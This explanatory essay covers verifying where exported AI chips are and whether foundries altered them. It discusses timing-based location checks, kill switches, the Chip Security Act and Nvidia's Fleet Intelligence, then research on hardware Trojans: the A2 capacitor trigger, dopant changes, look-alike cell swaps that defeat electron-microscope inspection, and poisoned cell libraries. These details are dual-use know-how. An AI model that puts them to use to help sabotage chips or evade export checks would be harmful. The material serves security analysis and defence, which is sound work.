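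Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms by fibre. A 10 ms reply rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China, even with the more generous limit. Near a border the method has to be much more precise. A reply to a server in Hanoi would have to arrive within about 3 ms to rule out the Chinese city of Nanning, about 330 km away, and a busy network could easily add more delay than that.

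A fast reply shows that the chip, or at least its key, is close to the server, but a slow reply shows very little because it could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a poor connection. A smuggler can slow a reply down but cannot remove the delay caused by distance. This is why Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the method rules out places that are too far away. The same article reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H20.

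The obvious way to cheat a location check is to extract the chip's key, leave a copy on a computer near the landmark and ship the chip somewhere else. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, concedes that software methods are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. The ProASIC3's single shared key took a day to extract and opened a whole range of products. If every GPU had its own key and each took a day to extract, one laboratory would need about 27 years to extract the keys from 10,000 GPUs, though stealing them from the manufacturer's records would avoid that work.

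Cost does not seem to be a serious obstacle. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The system has a major limitation because a chip in a warehouse or a shipping container cannot respond. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests combining timing checks with inspections. An unexplained failure to respond could trigger an inspection.

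### Locating a chip and switching it off

Reporting a chip's location and disabling the chip are different functions. To report its location, a chip only has to respond to queries, and an owner with something to hide can disconnect it. The authorities then know that the chip is missing but not where it is, and the chip still works.

A kill switch needs a circuit or firmware that stops the chip, either when it receives a command or when it fails to receive regular permission to continue. The permission version is harder to evade by unplugging the network cable, because the chip stops when permissions no longer arrive. It is also riskier for honest owners, because a network fault or a mistake at the licensing office could shut down a working data centre. Anyone who stole the signing key for stop commands could disable chips on purpose.

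In August 2025, Nvidia argued mainly against kill switches. The company listed medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the uses of its GPUs, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. These are good arguments against remote disabling, but they are much weaker against a timing check, which cannot stop a scanner.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

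Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, two months before the H20 summons. It would direct the US Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted to countries such as China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits (definition quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Timing checks are another option, and the Commerce Department would decide what to require. Rehman objects that a smuggler can prepare for a periodic audit, so inspectors should also come at random.

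Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The department also has a year to write a rule for reporting to the government any chips whose location nobody can confirm and any attempts to fool the checks. The Act would not require a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a device from working outside a permitted area), according to a clause quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill. Foster plans to propose a stricter measure next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online.

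The bill is close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional negotiators needed to include it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

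The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. But Infobae reports that Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed in technical discussions that they could comply, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an obvious interest in telling this story, but the CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". A company can believe that and still doubt that the checks would work across millions of chips, so Nvidia's reported view does not quite contradict the association's.

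Nvidia then adopted a limited form of tracking. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

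When Nvidia previewed Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it was an optional maintenance service for spotting overheating, faults and idle machines. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud. The agent, whose source code is public, can read the state of a GPU but not change it. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that Nvidia could not use the service to switch off a smuggled chip.

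It has clear gaps as a defence against smuggling. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which would fill only about 1,400 Blackwell racks. A smuggler who buys through a company that is not a neocloud falls outside the new requirement, and one who takes delivery can leave the agent off. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for customers who do not comply.

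According to Nvidia, the service offers attestation, a signed report that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, without that check. Nvidia has confirmed that the software can show which country a GPU is in, but its introduction to the service did not explain how.

### Whether a required control costs buyers' trust

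Nvidia and other opponents of mandatory controls argue that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips if the US government can require hidden functions in them. They most often cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the government promoted in 1993 while keeping a way to obtain its keys. Only one commercial phone used it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, an American policy group that opposes the Chip Security Act.

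Clipper is good evidence that buyers avoid a product when they know a government can read their messages. It is weaker evidence that they would avoid chips with location checks, which do not expose what a customer computes. Clipper's best-known technical failure came to light in 1994, when the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. Location checks could fail in the same way if smugglers could evade them without outsiders gaining any power over honest users' chips.

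The ProASIC3 more strongly supports the claim that built-in access is dangerous. Its maker apparently intended the access for testing, but outsiders found the key. Any system that relies on the same secret in every chip risks the same result. A location check with a different key in each chip limits the damage, because someone who stole one key could impersonate only that chip and could not reprogram any chip.

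Opponents are also right that suspicion can hurt sales, though the H20 dispute complicates their case. The CAC acted when the Chip Security Act was only a proposal, and Nvidia's denial did not restore demand. If talk of tracking is enough to alarm Beijing, Nvidia may already have lost many of the sales there that tracking would put at risk. Customers elsewhere have fewer alternatives and may accept tracking to get chips at all. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped to win export approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). His view may not reflect that of foreign governments, which have more reason to worry about depending on Washington.

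Supporters of controls reply that a documented function open to inspection is not a backdoor. Nvidia made a similar distinction in 2025 between optional software that the user controls and a switch in the hardware. Fleet Intelligence is software, and customers know about it, but it is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds. It is still much closer to a debug port than to a backdoor by the definitions above, because the customer can read the agent's code and see what it sends.

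A function can do harm even when it is disclosed. Fleet Intelligence collects data on how heavily each GPU is used and how much power it draws, and Nvidia could probably use that data to tell when a customer is training a large model. Even a timing check alone would let whoever runs the landmarks count a customer's online chips. A foreign defence ministry that understood all this might refuse for that reason.

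A customer can inspect the agent but not the GPU's silicon or most of its firmware, so an audit cannot rule out a second, undocumented function. A later firmware update could also change what the GPU does. Nvidia signs the firmware that its GPUs accept, and a future law could require an update that adds a way to disable them. A customer could refuse to install it, but would then also miss Nvidia's later security fixes.

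## A change made at the factory: the A2 experiment

The ProASIC3's hidden access came from the company that designed the chip. A foundry could also add something to an honest designer's chip after the designer's last check of the layout file. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, built a working example at the University of Michigan. Their chip contains an extra circuit that lets an unprivileged program take full control of the processor. The circuit's trigger is about as large as one or two ordinary cells.

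### The attacker's position

Yang and colleagues assume that the chip's code is correct, that the layout sent to the foundry matches it, and that a trusted party will test the finished chips. The attacker works at the foundry and has only the layout file, in which no wire or cell has a name. They cannot enlarge the chip or move anything already on it, so a new circuit has to fit into the gaps between existing cells. They also don't know which tests will be run on the chips, so the circuit has to stay inactive under almost any program.

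Nearly every chip has such gaps, because the wires need room. Cells usually cover 60 to 70% of the area set aside for logic. In the Michigan chip they covered 80%, which left the attacker less space than usual.

The team chose the OR1200, an open-source 32-bit processor about as complex as a mid-range ARM chip and much simpler than a server processor. The OR1200 stores its current privilege mode in a single bit, 0 for user and 1 for supervisor. A2 changes this bit, so the gates that check the mode work correctly on a false value, whereas the Ibex attack by Dorschel and colleagues changes the gates themselves.

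A conventional trigger that counts rare events can take hundreds of gates. A2 instead uses a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. A little charge flows in each time a certain wire switches, and it leaks away when the wire isn't switching. Ordinary software switches the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor. A program written for the purpose can switch it often enough, and once the capacitor fills, the circuit changes the privilege bit. When that program stops, the charge drains and the trigger resets.

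### Results from ten chips

The team had the processor made on a 65-nanometre process. It covers 2.1 mm², of which A2 takes up less than 0.08%. A purely digital circuit that the researchers designed to do the same job as A2 needed 91 cells.

The researchers tested ten chips at six temperatures between −25 and 100 °C. Each chip contained a simple version of the trigger and a more elaborate one, and both worked in every chip at every temperature. They also ran five ordinary benchmark programs, chosen to exercise different parts of the processor, and none of them set off either trigger.

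The experiment gives strong evidence that the circuit works in real silicon, but weaker evidence that a foundry employee could put it there. The team had laid out the processor, so it already knew which wire was which. A real attacker would have to reconstruct a netlist from the layout and then find the right wire and bit. Yang and colleagues expect standard verification tools to make this possible, but concede that it is harder.

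### Why the circuit is hard to notice

A tester may find the exchanged cells in Ibex by accident because they have no trigger, but adding one would make them easier for an inspector to see. A2 largely avoids this common trade-off because its trigger is both selective and very small.

Measuring the chip's power use doesn't help much either. The processor drew 16.6 to 23.7 milliwatts while running the benchmarks, and the measurements varied by up to 3 microwatts. In simulation, the trigger uses at most 0.5 microwatts. It slows one signal by about 1.2 picoseconds, while the processor's clock cycle lasts about 4,000 picoseconds. Under an electron microscope, the added cell looks much like its neighbours.

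An AI accelerator has far more places to hide the same circuit. On a compute die of about 800 mm², roughly the size of Blackwell's, it would cover at most two millionths of the area, and probably less on a modern process. Yang and colleagues expected complex processors to be easier targets for this reason, although such processors have several copies of many circuits, so an attacker's program may not always switch the wire that feeds the trigger.

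### What testing cannot reach

A trigger made of two 32-bit numbers, like the one imagined for the privilege rule, works as a single 64-bit value. Trying every value at a billion a second would take 2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ seconds, or about 585 years, and on average a tester would find the right one after half that time. A one-minute factory test would have about one chance in 300 million of finding it. A thousand testers working in parallel could finish the search in about seven months, but the attacker could easily counter this by requiring two such values in a row, which would lengthen the search to about 10¹⁹ years.

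This limit applies to any test that feeds a chip inputs and looks at its outputs, because the test shows only how the chip responds to the inputs someone tried. A processor also has memory, so its response can depend on all its earlier inputs, and the number of possible input sequences grows exponentially with their length. Factory tests still work well for manufacturing defects because engineers know which gates should be on the chip and can choose patterns that exercise each of them, but they can't do this for a gate they don't know about.

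A2 is even harder to find this way because its trigger responds to how often something happens, so a tester could try every value once without setting it off. Yang and colleagues add that a tester who did set it off might not notice, because most programs run the same way in either privilege mode.

Testers can improve their odds by aiming at unusual situations inside the processor. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to write programs that provoke such situations, which the researchers had identified in a published processor design. On two other open-source processors, the programs triggered more than 80% of the rarest 5% of events. The researchers could check this because they simulated the processors and watched their internal signals. The buyer of a sealed chip can run the same programs but cannot see whether they triggered the event, and triggering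 it once would not fill A2's capacitor.

### Changes to doping and to finished layouts

An attacker at a foundry may not need to add a circuit. Three years before A2, a team presented a method that alters doping, the small amounts of other elements that determine how each part of a transistor conducts. The extended version, *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), showed how this can fix a gate's output permanently at 0 or 1 without changing any wire.

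They applied the method in simulation to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such numbers as encryption keys, so nobody should be able to predict them. The generator produces 128-bit numbers, but in the altered version only 32 of the bits that determine each number were unpredictable. Someone who knew about the change would have about 4.3 billion possibilities to try, which takes about four seconds at a billion a second. The numbers still passed NIST's standard statistical tests, and the design passed its built-in self-test.

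In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues stripped a specially made chip down to the layer just above the transistors and could tell the types of doping apart with an electron microscope. This disproved, within a year, Becker and colleagues' belief that inspectors could hardly ever see the change. But the inspection takes more work, because photographing this layer can take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a layer of metal wiring.

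Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, examined how quickly someone could alter a finished layout, a question A2 had left partly open. Their chip, also made on a 65-nanometre process, has four encryption circuits. Acting as the attacker, they used commercial design software to add a Trojan to each circuit that leaks the encryption key through small steps in the chip's power use. The computer work for all four took 1 hour and 11 minutes, and the attack succeeded on all 25 packaged chips.

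That time doesn't include finding the encryption circuit in the layout, which depends on the attacker's skill. Perez and Pagliarini assume the attacker can recognise it, since common encryption circuits have a regular structure. EEJournal's *Let me sail, let me sail* doubted that an insider would find both the circuit and the signal that shows when it is working, but still considered the danger real. The attacker must also measure the power use of a finished device, whereas A2 only requires someone to run a program. Measuring power use is much harder in a guarded data centre than on a laboratory bench.

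### Defences and the conditions of their tests

**On-chip monitors.** Yang and colleagues thought the best defence against A2 was to monitor the chip's digital behaviour while it runs. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes building a detector for analogue Trojans into the processor. A monitor can, for example, watch a few sensitive wires and interrupt the processor when one switches unusually often. Unlike a factory test, it is still running when an attacker uses the trigger. But the designers have to guess which wires to watch, and the foundry they are worried about also makes the monitor. Becker and colleagues warned that an attacker could alter detection circuits too.

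Becker and colleagues estimated that comparing a suspect chip's emissions or power use with those of a clean chip can reveal a Trojan down to about a thousandth or a ten-thousandth the size of the design. A2's trigger used at most about one part in 40,000 of the processor's power. The Trojans that Perez and Pagliarini added are easier to detect because they become active after every encryption, and the two researchers concede that advanced power analysis could find them.

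In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) propose using power measurements to screen microcontrollers, the small processors in everyday equipment. They train a neural network on measurements from normal devices, and it flags any device that behaves differently. They intend this as a quick way to pick out parts for laboratory examination, which can take days or weeks per device. The method is a proof of concept and needs normal devices to learn from. If a foundry had put the same Trojan in every chip, the network would learn to treat it as normal.

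*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a clean chip for comparison. It records a chip's electromagnetic emissions during many operations, and software sorts the recordings into groups. If a Trojan becomes active partway through, the recordings made while it is active should form a separate group.

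They tested this on an FPGA running a common encryption method, with four known Trojans that they activated during the test. In one trial, they fed the circuit 1,000 different inputs. The Trojan switched on about halfway through and stayed on, and the recordings separated clearly into two groups. They count a device as suspicious only if the software attributes at least about a fifth of the activity to the unusual group. If a Trojan stays dormant throughout the test, there are no unusual recordings for the software to separate, so the method still depends on someone activating the Trojan.

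Designers could try to leave no space for an added circuit. Perez and Pagliarini estimated that cells would have to cover more than 95% of the area for this to work. That would be very difficult on a modern process, and the extra transistors could increase the power the chip wastes when idle by 40 to 50%. Filler that does nothing would not help, because an attacker can remove it.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested more sophisticated layouts. Four teams with 23 designers in total tried to harden layouts for a 7-nanometre process, and three attackers tried to insert Trojans. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. Neither side could rely on filler, and the defenders had to keep the chips manufacturable and fast enough. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses the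 attackers could exploit.

Under the contest rules, the attackers knew which storage elements held sensitive data and how fast the circuits had to run, which a real insider would have to work out. They also didn't have to hide their Trojans from later testing. The contest therefore shows that careful layout alone won't keep Trojans out, but not how many would survive until the chip reached a customer.

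Designers can also hide parts of the design from the foundry, for instance by having a second factory add some of the wiring.

### Would a foundry risk it?

The usual objection, and a serious one, is that no foundry would sabotage a customer's chip because discovery would ruin the foundry. A contract manufacturer like TSMC depends on hundreds of companies trusting it with their most valuable files. One confirmed Trojan could drive many of them to a competitor and bring lawsuits or prosecution. Unlike malicious software, which an intruder can delete, an altered gate would also remain as permanent evidence in the chips already sold.

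The threat of ruin deters a company less when discovery is less likely, and A2 makes discovery less likely. Accusers would also have to identify the right culprit. In the ProASIC3 case, rumours blamed Chinese factories for access that the American designers had almost certainly built in. An accused foundry could blame the design house or a supplier, at least until someone compared the silicon with the layout file. A government might also force a foundry to cooperate, whatever the commercial risk.

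The argument's bigger weakness is its assumption that the foundry acts as a single decision-maker. An employee who takes a bribe doesn't bear the company's losses. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to the files could swap cells, and coworkers following normal procedures would then unknowingly manufacture the altered design. Perez and Pagliarini also assume a single attacker, working in the short period when foundry staff prepare a layout for production. Metzger (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a mailing-list reply to Becker's work, made the same point about the whole industry. He didn't particularly distrust hardware engineers, but he didn't want to have to trust every individual in a long supply chain. The industry association SEMI reports a similar concern about contractors and outside vendors with access to design files.

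Such an insider would still face obstacles. Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove a rogue engineer could insert a given Trojan without disturbing a tightly scheduled and closely checked production process. A foundry can log every file access, require two people to approve changes and compare the mask data with the customer's original, though that comparison has to allow for the distortions mask makers add on purpose.

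A foundry that fears scandal has good reason to pay for these controls, but it also has a reason to keep quiet if it catches an insider. Concern for reputation makes deliberate sabotage by a foundry's management unlikely, while the risk from an insider depends on internal controls that customers can rarely examine.

### Confirmed cases

Nobody has publicly confirmed a Trojan that a factory inserted into a commercial chip. In 2013, Becker and colleagues knew of no hardware Trojan in practice. In a 2023 study for Germany's cybersecurity research agency, *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues still found no reports of one "in the wild". No confirmed case appears to have become public since, and the 2025 and 2026 experiments described above used Trojans that researchers had supplied themselves.

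Perez and Pagliarini note that the industry does not routinely take chips apart to search for changes, which makes this record less reassuring. Still, the lack of known cases is some evidence against widespread sabotage, because a Trojan in a popular product would be in thousands of chips that any well-equipped laboratory could buy and examine. It is much weaker evidence against a change to a chip made in small numbers for one customer, such as a defence ministry, since outsiders may never obtain a sample.

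## Checking finished silicon against its design: the Bochum tests

Anyone who wants to know whether a foundry altered a chip can take one apart, photograph it, and compare the images with the layout file. In 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, tested this method on four chips with about 3.4 million cells and found 37 of 40 planted changes. Dorschel and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later re-examined the images and found pairs of cells that look the same but do different things. An attacker who knew about these pairs could have evaded the inspection.

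### Photographing a chip from below

A chip's transistors lie under many layers of wiring. An inspector can reach them from the top by removing one layer at a time, photographing each. The inspector has to keep the surface flat and stop before damaging the next layer, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on taking chips apart. Software can then reconstruct the netlist, including the wires, from the photographs.

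Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, reached the transistors from the back of the chip instead. To check that each cell was the one listed in the layout file, they needed to see only the lowest layer. They milled away material from the back and dissolved the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide until the undersides of the cells were visible.

They photographed this layer with a scanning electron microscope, which moves a beam of electrons across a surface. Each picture covers only a tiny area, so they took several thousand and joined them with software. The joined image was a mirror image of the layout because they had photographed the chip from behind, and it was slightly trapezoidal because of small errors in the joining. The software corrected for both, then used the coordinates in the layout file to cut out a picture of every cell and label it with the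 type given in the file.

The software then made two comparisons, one to find added cells and the other to find exchanged cells. Filler cells, which do nothing, occupy the gaps between logic cells. Logic cells contain vias, tiny vertical contacts to the wiring above that appear as bright spots, so bright spots where the layout file lists only filler suggest that someone has added a cell. To find exchanged cells, the software took one picture of each cell type as a template and compared it with every other cell that had the same label. An inverter that looks unlike the other inverters is suspicious. Because the templates come from the chip under inspection, the method needs a correct layout file but no second chip known to be clean.

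Inspecting a chip this way destroys it. Electrons don't travel far into a material, so the microscope shows only the surface, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The inspector has to remove everything that covers the layer of interest, which in Bochum included the chip's silicon base. A buyer therefore has to judge the remaining chips from the ones the laboratory destroyed.

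Imaging a chip from below is quicker than removing every layer, but it doesn't check the upper wiring. The Bochum method would therefore miss a wire that someone at the foundry rerouted without changing the cells. Ordinary images may also fail to show a change in doping.

### Forty planted changes

The researchers split into a red team, which planted changes, and a blue team, which looked for them without knowing what or where they were. Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the group had both the layout files and the real chips. The chips came from 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, where a smaller number means a newer process with smaller circuits.

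Nobody can build a Trojan into a finished chip, so Moos altered the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Each chip's file had ten changes at random positions, of which four imitated an added cell and six imitated an exchanged one. The blue team then compared the altered files with pictures of the untouched chips. Altering the files is a reasonable substitute for altering the chips, because the software only checks for differences between the file and the picture.

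| Process | Cells | Area photographed | Added cells found | Exchanged cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

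The blue team found all 16 added cells. An inspector with the layout file would probably also notice the extra cell in an attack like A2, because the cell resembles its neighbours but the file shows a gap or filler in that place. Exchanged cells were harder to find, and the blue team missed three of the six on the newest chip.

The software also flagged 517 cells that nobody had changed, or about 0.015% of the total. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row. Only about one flagged cell in 15 was a real discrepancy, and only about one in 52 on the 28-nanometre chip. This was tolerable because a person can look through a few hundred pictures fairly quickly.

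Endres Puschner, who led part of the work, saw reason for "cautious optimism". Steffen Becker, who led the rest, thought that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would improve detection, and that machine learning could probably find the changes the team had missed.

### Poor pictures or look-alike cells?

The 28-nanometre chip had the poorest images and a larger, more complex cell library, and the 2023 results could not show which had caused the misses. A better microscope would solve the image problem, but it would be little help if different cells in the library looked alike. The red team had also chosen its replacement cells at random, whereas a real attacker would look for ones that resembled the originals.

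To separate the two explanations, Dorschel and colleagues reduced each cell to its pattern of vias. They took 50 pictures of each cell type, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removes bright specks that show up in only one or two pictures and leaves something close to the pattern the library's designers drew.

They then compared the patterns of different cell types. The software shifts one pattern over the other to match as many vias as possible, and two vias match if they are less than half the minimum feature spacing apart. The similarity score is

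similarity = matching vias ÷ total vias

The worked example compares two versions of an OR gate, and 12 of 16 vias match. Of the other four, two appear in only one of the cells and two are out of position, so the score is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75. Identical patterns score 1, and patterns with nothing in common score 0.

Dorschel and colleagues calculated this score for every pair of cells that have the same width but different functions. They chose these pairs because a cell of a different width would not fit neatly into the other's space, and an attacker gains nothing by exchanging two cells that do the same job. They also repeated the 2023 search for exchanged cells, using vias instead of whole pictures.

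| Process | Mean similarity | Pairs with a score of 1 | False alarms for exchanged cells, 2023 method | False alarms for exchanged cells, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0.373 | 0 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 343 | 91 |

The 2026 method found all 24 exchanged cells, including the three the blue team had missed, so none of the red team's randomly chosen replacements looked exactly like the cell it replaced. The blue team missed those three because of noisy pictures and the way the software compared them.

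But some different cells have identical via patterns, and sharper images of the same layer would not tell them apart. In a harder test, Dorschel and colleagues treated every cell in the ten most similar pairs as if someone had swapped it. At 28 nanometres, their method usually failed on the five identical pairs and did much better on the other five. At 90 nanometres, it had serious trouble with only one pair.

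Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites. Four of the five pairs that look identical at 28 nanometres are an inverter and a buffer. The fifth is an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, whose output is 1 when they are the same. Opposites are useful to an attacker because swapping them can reverse a decision. Swaps of this kind let every program pass the privilege check in the altered Ibex processors. Dorschel and colleagues concluded that an inspector using images of the same quality as the published ones would not see the change.

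On the 65-nanometre chip, the via method misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias and produced more than 5,000 false alarms, while the older method produced six. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both, since they tend to fail for different reasons.

Dorschel and colleagues also predict that look-alikes will become more common as circuits shrink, because tighter packing leads to more regular patterns. The evidence for this is thin, because the mean score hardly changes between 90 and 40 nanometres and the trend therefore depends on a single 28-nanometre library. Part of that library's difference may come from its designers' habits. The researchers also mention a separate study of a 55-nanometre library that found many similar cells but no identical via patterns.

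They also acknowledge that their result applies only to these images and this method of analysis. Microscopy that makes doping visible could distinguish some of the look-alikes, though it would be expensive across a whole die. They considered only exchanged cells and did not check whether electrical tests would reveal them, although they expect that detecting them this way would be very difficult.

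### Leaving look-alikes out of the design

A design house can avoid this problem with little overhead by finding the look-alike pairs in a library and telling its synthesis software not to use them. Dorschel and colleagues did this for the 28-nanometre Ibex design by excluding the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. The overhead was 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power.

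To implement the privilege rule, the software might choose a different inverter that doesn't look like any buffer, or build the same logic from other gates. An attacker at the foundry would still have the excluded cells, but none of them would pass for a cell the design uses.

A design house has to do this analysis only once per library. If the process design kit gives the via positions, the design house can calculate the scores without photographing a chip. Dorschel and colleagues would also like foundries to adopt a rule that no two cell types may share a via pattern.

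Excluding look-alike cells does not prevent an exchange, so it helps only if someone later inspects the chip. The design house also has to exclude them before tape-out. For a chip already in production, it can at best list the cells that have look-alikes and check those in some other way.

### When the library itself is compromised

Both the inspection and this remedy depend on a trustworthy cell library, but the library usually comes from the foundry. *LIB-TRAP* (Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the foundry gives its customer a library with dormant Trojans in some of the cells. The customer designs a chip with these cells, and the design behaves normally. The foundry then replaces the dormant Trojan cells with active versions during manufacturing.

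This undermines the golden reference, because the foundry also supplies the customer's figures for the power and speed of each cell. It could weaken inspection too. The layout file already contains the dormant circuits, so the finished chip may differ very little from the file. Dharavath and colleagues did not test whether a microscope would reveal the difference.

Dharavath and colleagues tested four common kinds of machine-learning classifier in simulation, on three circuits built with a 32-nanometre and a 130-nanometre library. The classifiers had to tell clean designs from compromised ones using totals such as area, power and number of cells. They were right only 24 to 40% of the time, which the researchers describe as near-random.

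This is weak evidence that the Trojans are hard to find. Random guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy as low as 24% suggests a small or uneven dataset. A change in a few cells is also hard to detect from totals for a whole design. The experiment shows that this crude check fails, but not how well a closer look at the cells would work.

Dharavath and colleagues suggest that the design house first check the cell library by comparing each cell's circuit diagram with its drawing and remeasuring the cell's speed and power with tools it trusts. They also suggest recording the power use of finished chips, and choosing trusted or open-source libraries whose cells have little unused space. They have not tested how well these measures work. Comparing diagrams and drawings looks the most promising, since a library has only hundreds of cell types and even a dormant circuit needs transistors.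 But the design house needs the full drawing of every cell and a diagram from someone other than the attacker.

### How many chips to destroy

A buyer cannot destroy every chip, so it has to take a sample. Suppose that a share *f* of the chips is altered and that inspection catches an altered chip with probability *s*. A chip picked at random then reveals the problem with probability *fs*. The chance that *n* chips in a row reveal nothing is (1 − *fs*)ⁿ, so

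probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspection is perfect, the buyer must inspect 299 chips to have 95% confidence of finding at least one altered chip. If inspection catches only half of the altered chips, the buyer must inspect 598. The number needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 ÷ (*fs*), where *f* is the fraction of chips altered and *s* is the fraction of altered chips that inspection catches. If one chip per thousand is altered, the buyer must therefore inspect about 3,000 chips even with perfect inspection.

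These are large numbers for expensive parts. A sample of 299 Blackwell GPUs would fill more than four racks. The formula assumes the sample is a small part of the supply, so a small order needs a slightly smaller sample. If ten chips in an order of 1,000 were altered, the buyer would still have to destroy about 260, roughly a quarter of the order.

By contrast, a change to the layout file or a mask appears in every chip made from the affected masks, so *f* is 1 and one chip is enough if the method can reveal the change. The A2 circuit and the exchanged cells in Ibex are changes of this kind. The buyer still has to sample each set of masks separately. Testing a Blackwell die from Phoenix, for example, would reveal little about masks used only in Taiwan.

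The formula also treats each inspection as an independent chance to find the change. This makes sense if the misses come from dust, which falls in different places on different chips. If every chip is altered and dust gives each one an even chance of escaping detection, five samples give 97% confidence. But if the attacker exchanged two cells that look identical, the inspector will miss the exchange in every chip, so *s* is zero and no number of samples will help. A buyer cannot tell which of these situations applies from an average detection rate, such as the three out of six at 28 nanometres.

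Laboratories can examine fewer chips by choosing ones that already look suspicious. According to Thummala and colleagues, laboratories usually reserve destructive methods for small samples, high-risk batches and parts that another check has flagged. If a quick power measurement could pick out a group in which 20% of the chips were altered, a laboratory would need to examine only 14 of them to be 95% confident of finding an altered one, assuming perfect inspection. But such a measurement could miss a circuit as small as A2's.

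### Looking inside without destroying the chip

X-rays pass through a chip, so they could in principle show every layer and leave the chip working. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland have produced three-dimensional images with a resolution of 4 nanometres. They move the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, record how it scatters the X-rays at each point and calculate the image from the overlapping measurements.

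The researchers cut the sample, which was less than 5 micrometres wide, out of a commercial chip, so this test was destructive too. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. At that rate, an 800 mm² die would take more than 180,000 years. A stronger X-ray beam might reduce the 40 hours to one, but the whole die would still take over 4,000 years.

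An inspector could instead examine a few selected places. The same institute has imaged part of a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of about 19 nanometres, using a related method that does not require cutting out a tiny sample. Aidukas and colleagues (2025) accept in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection of whole chips, and are working on faster ways to collect the data.

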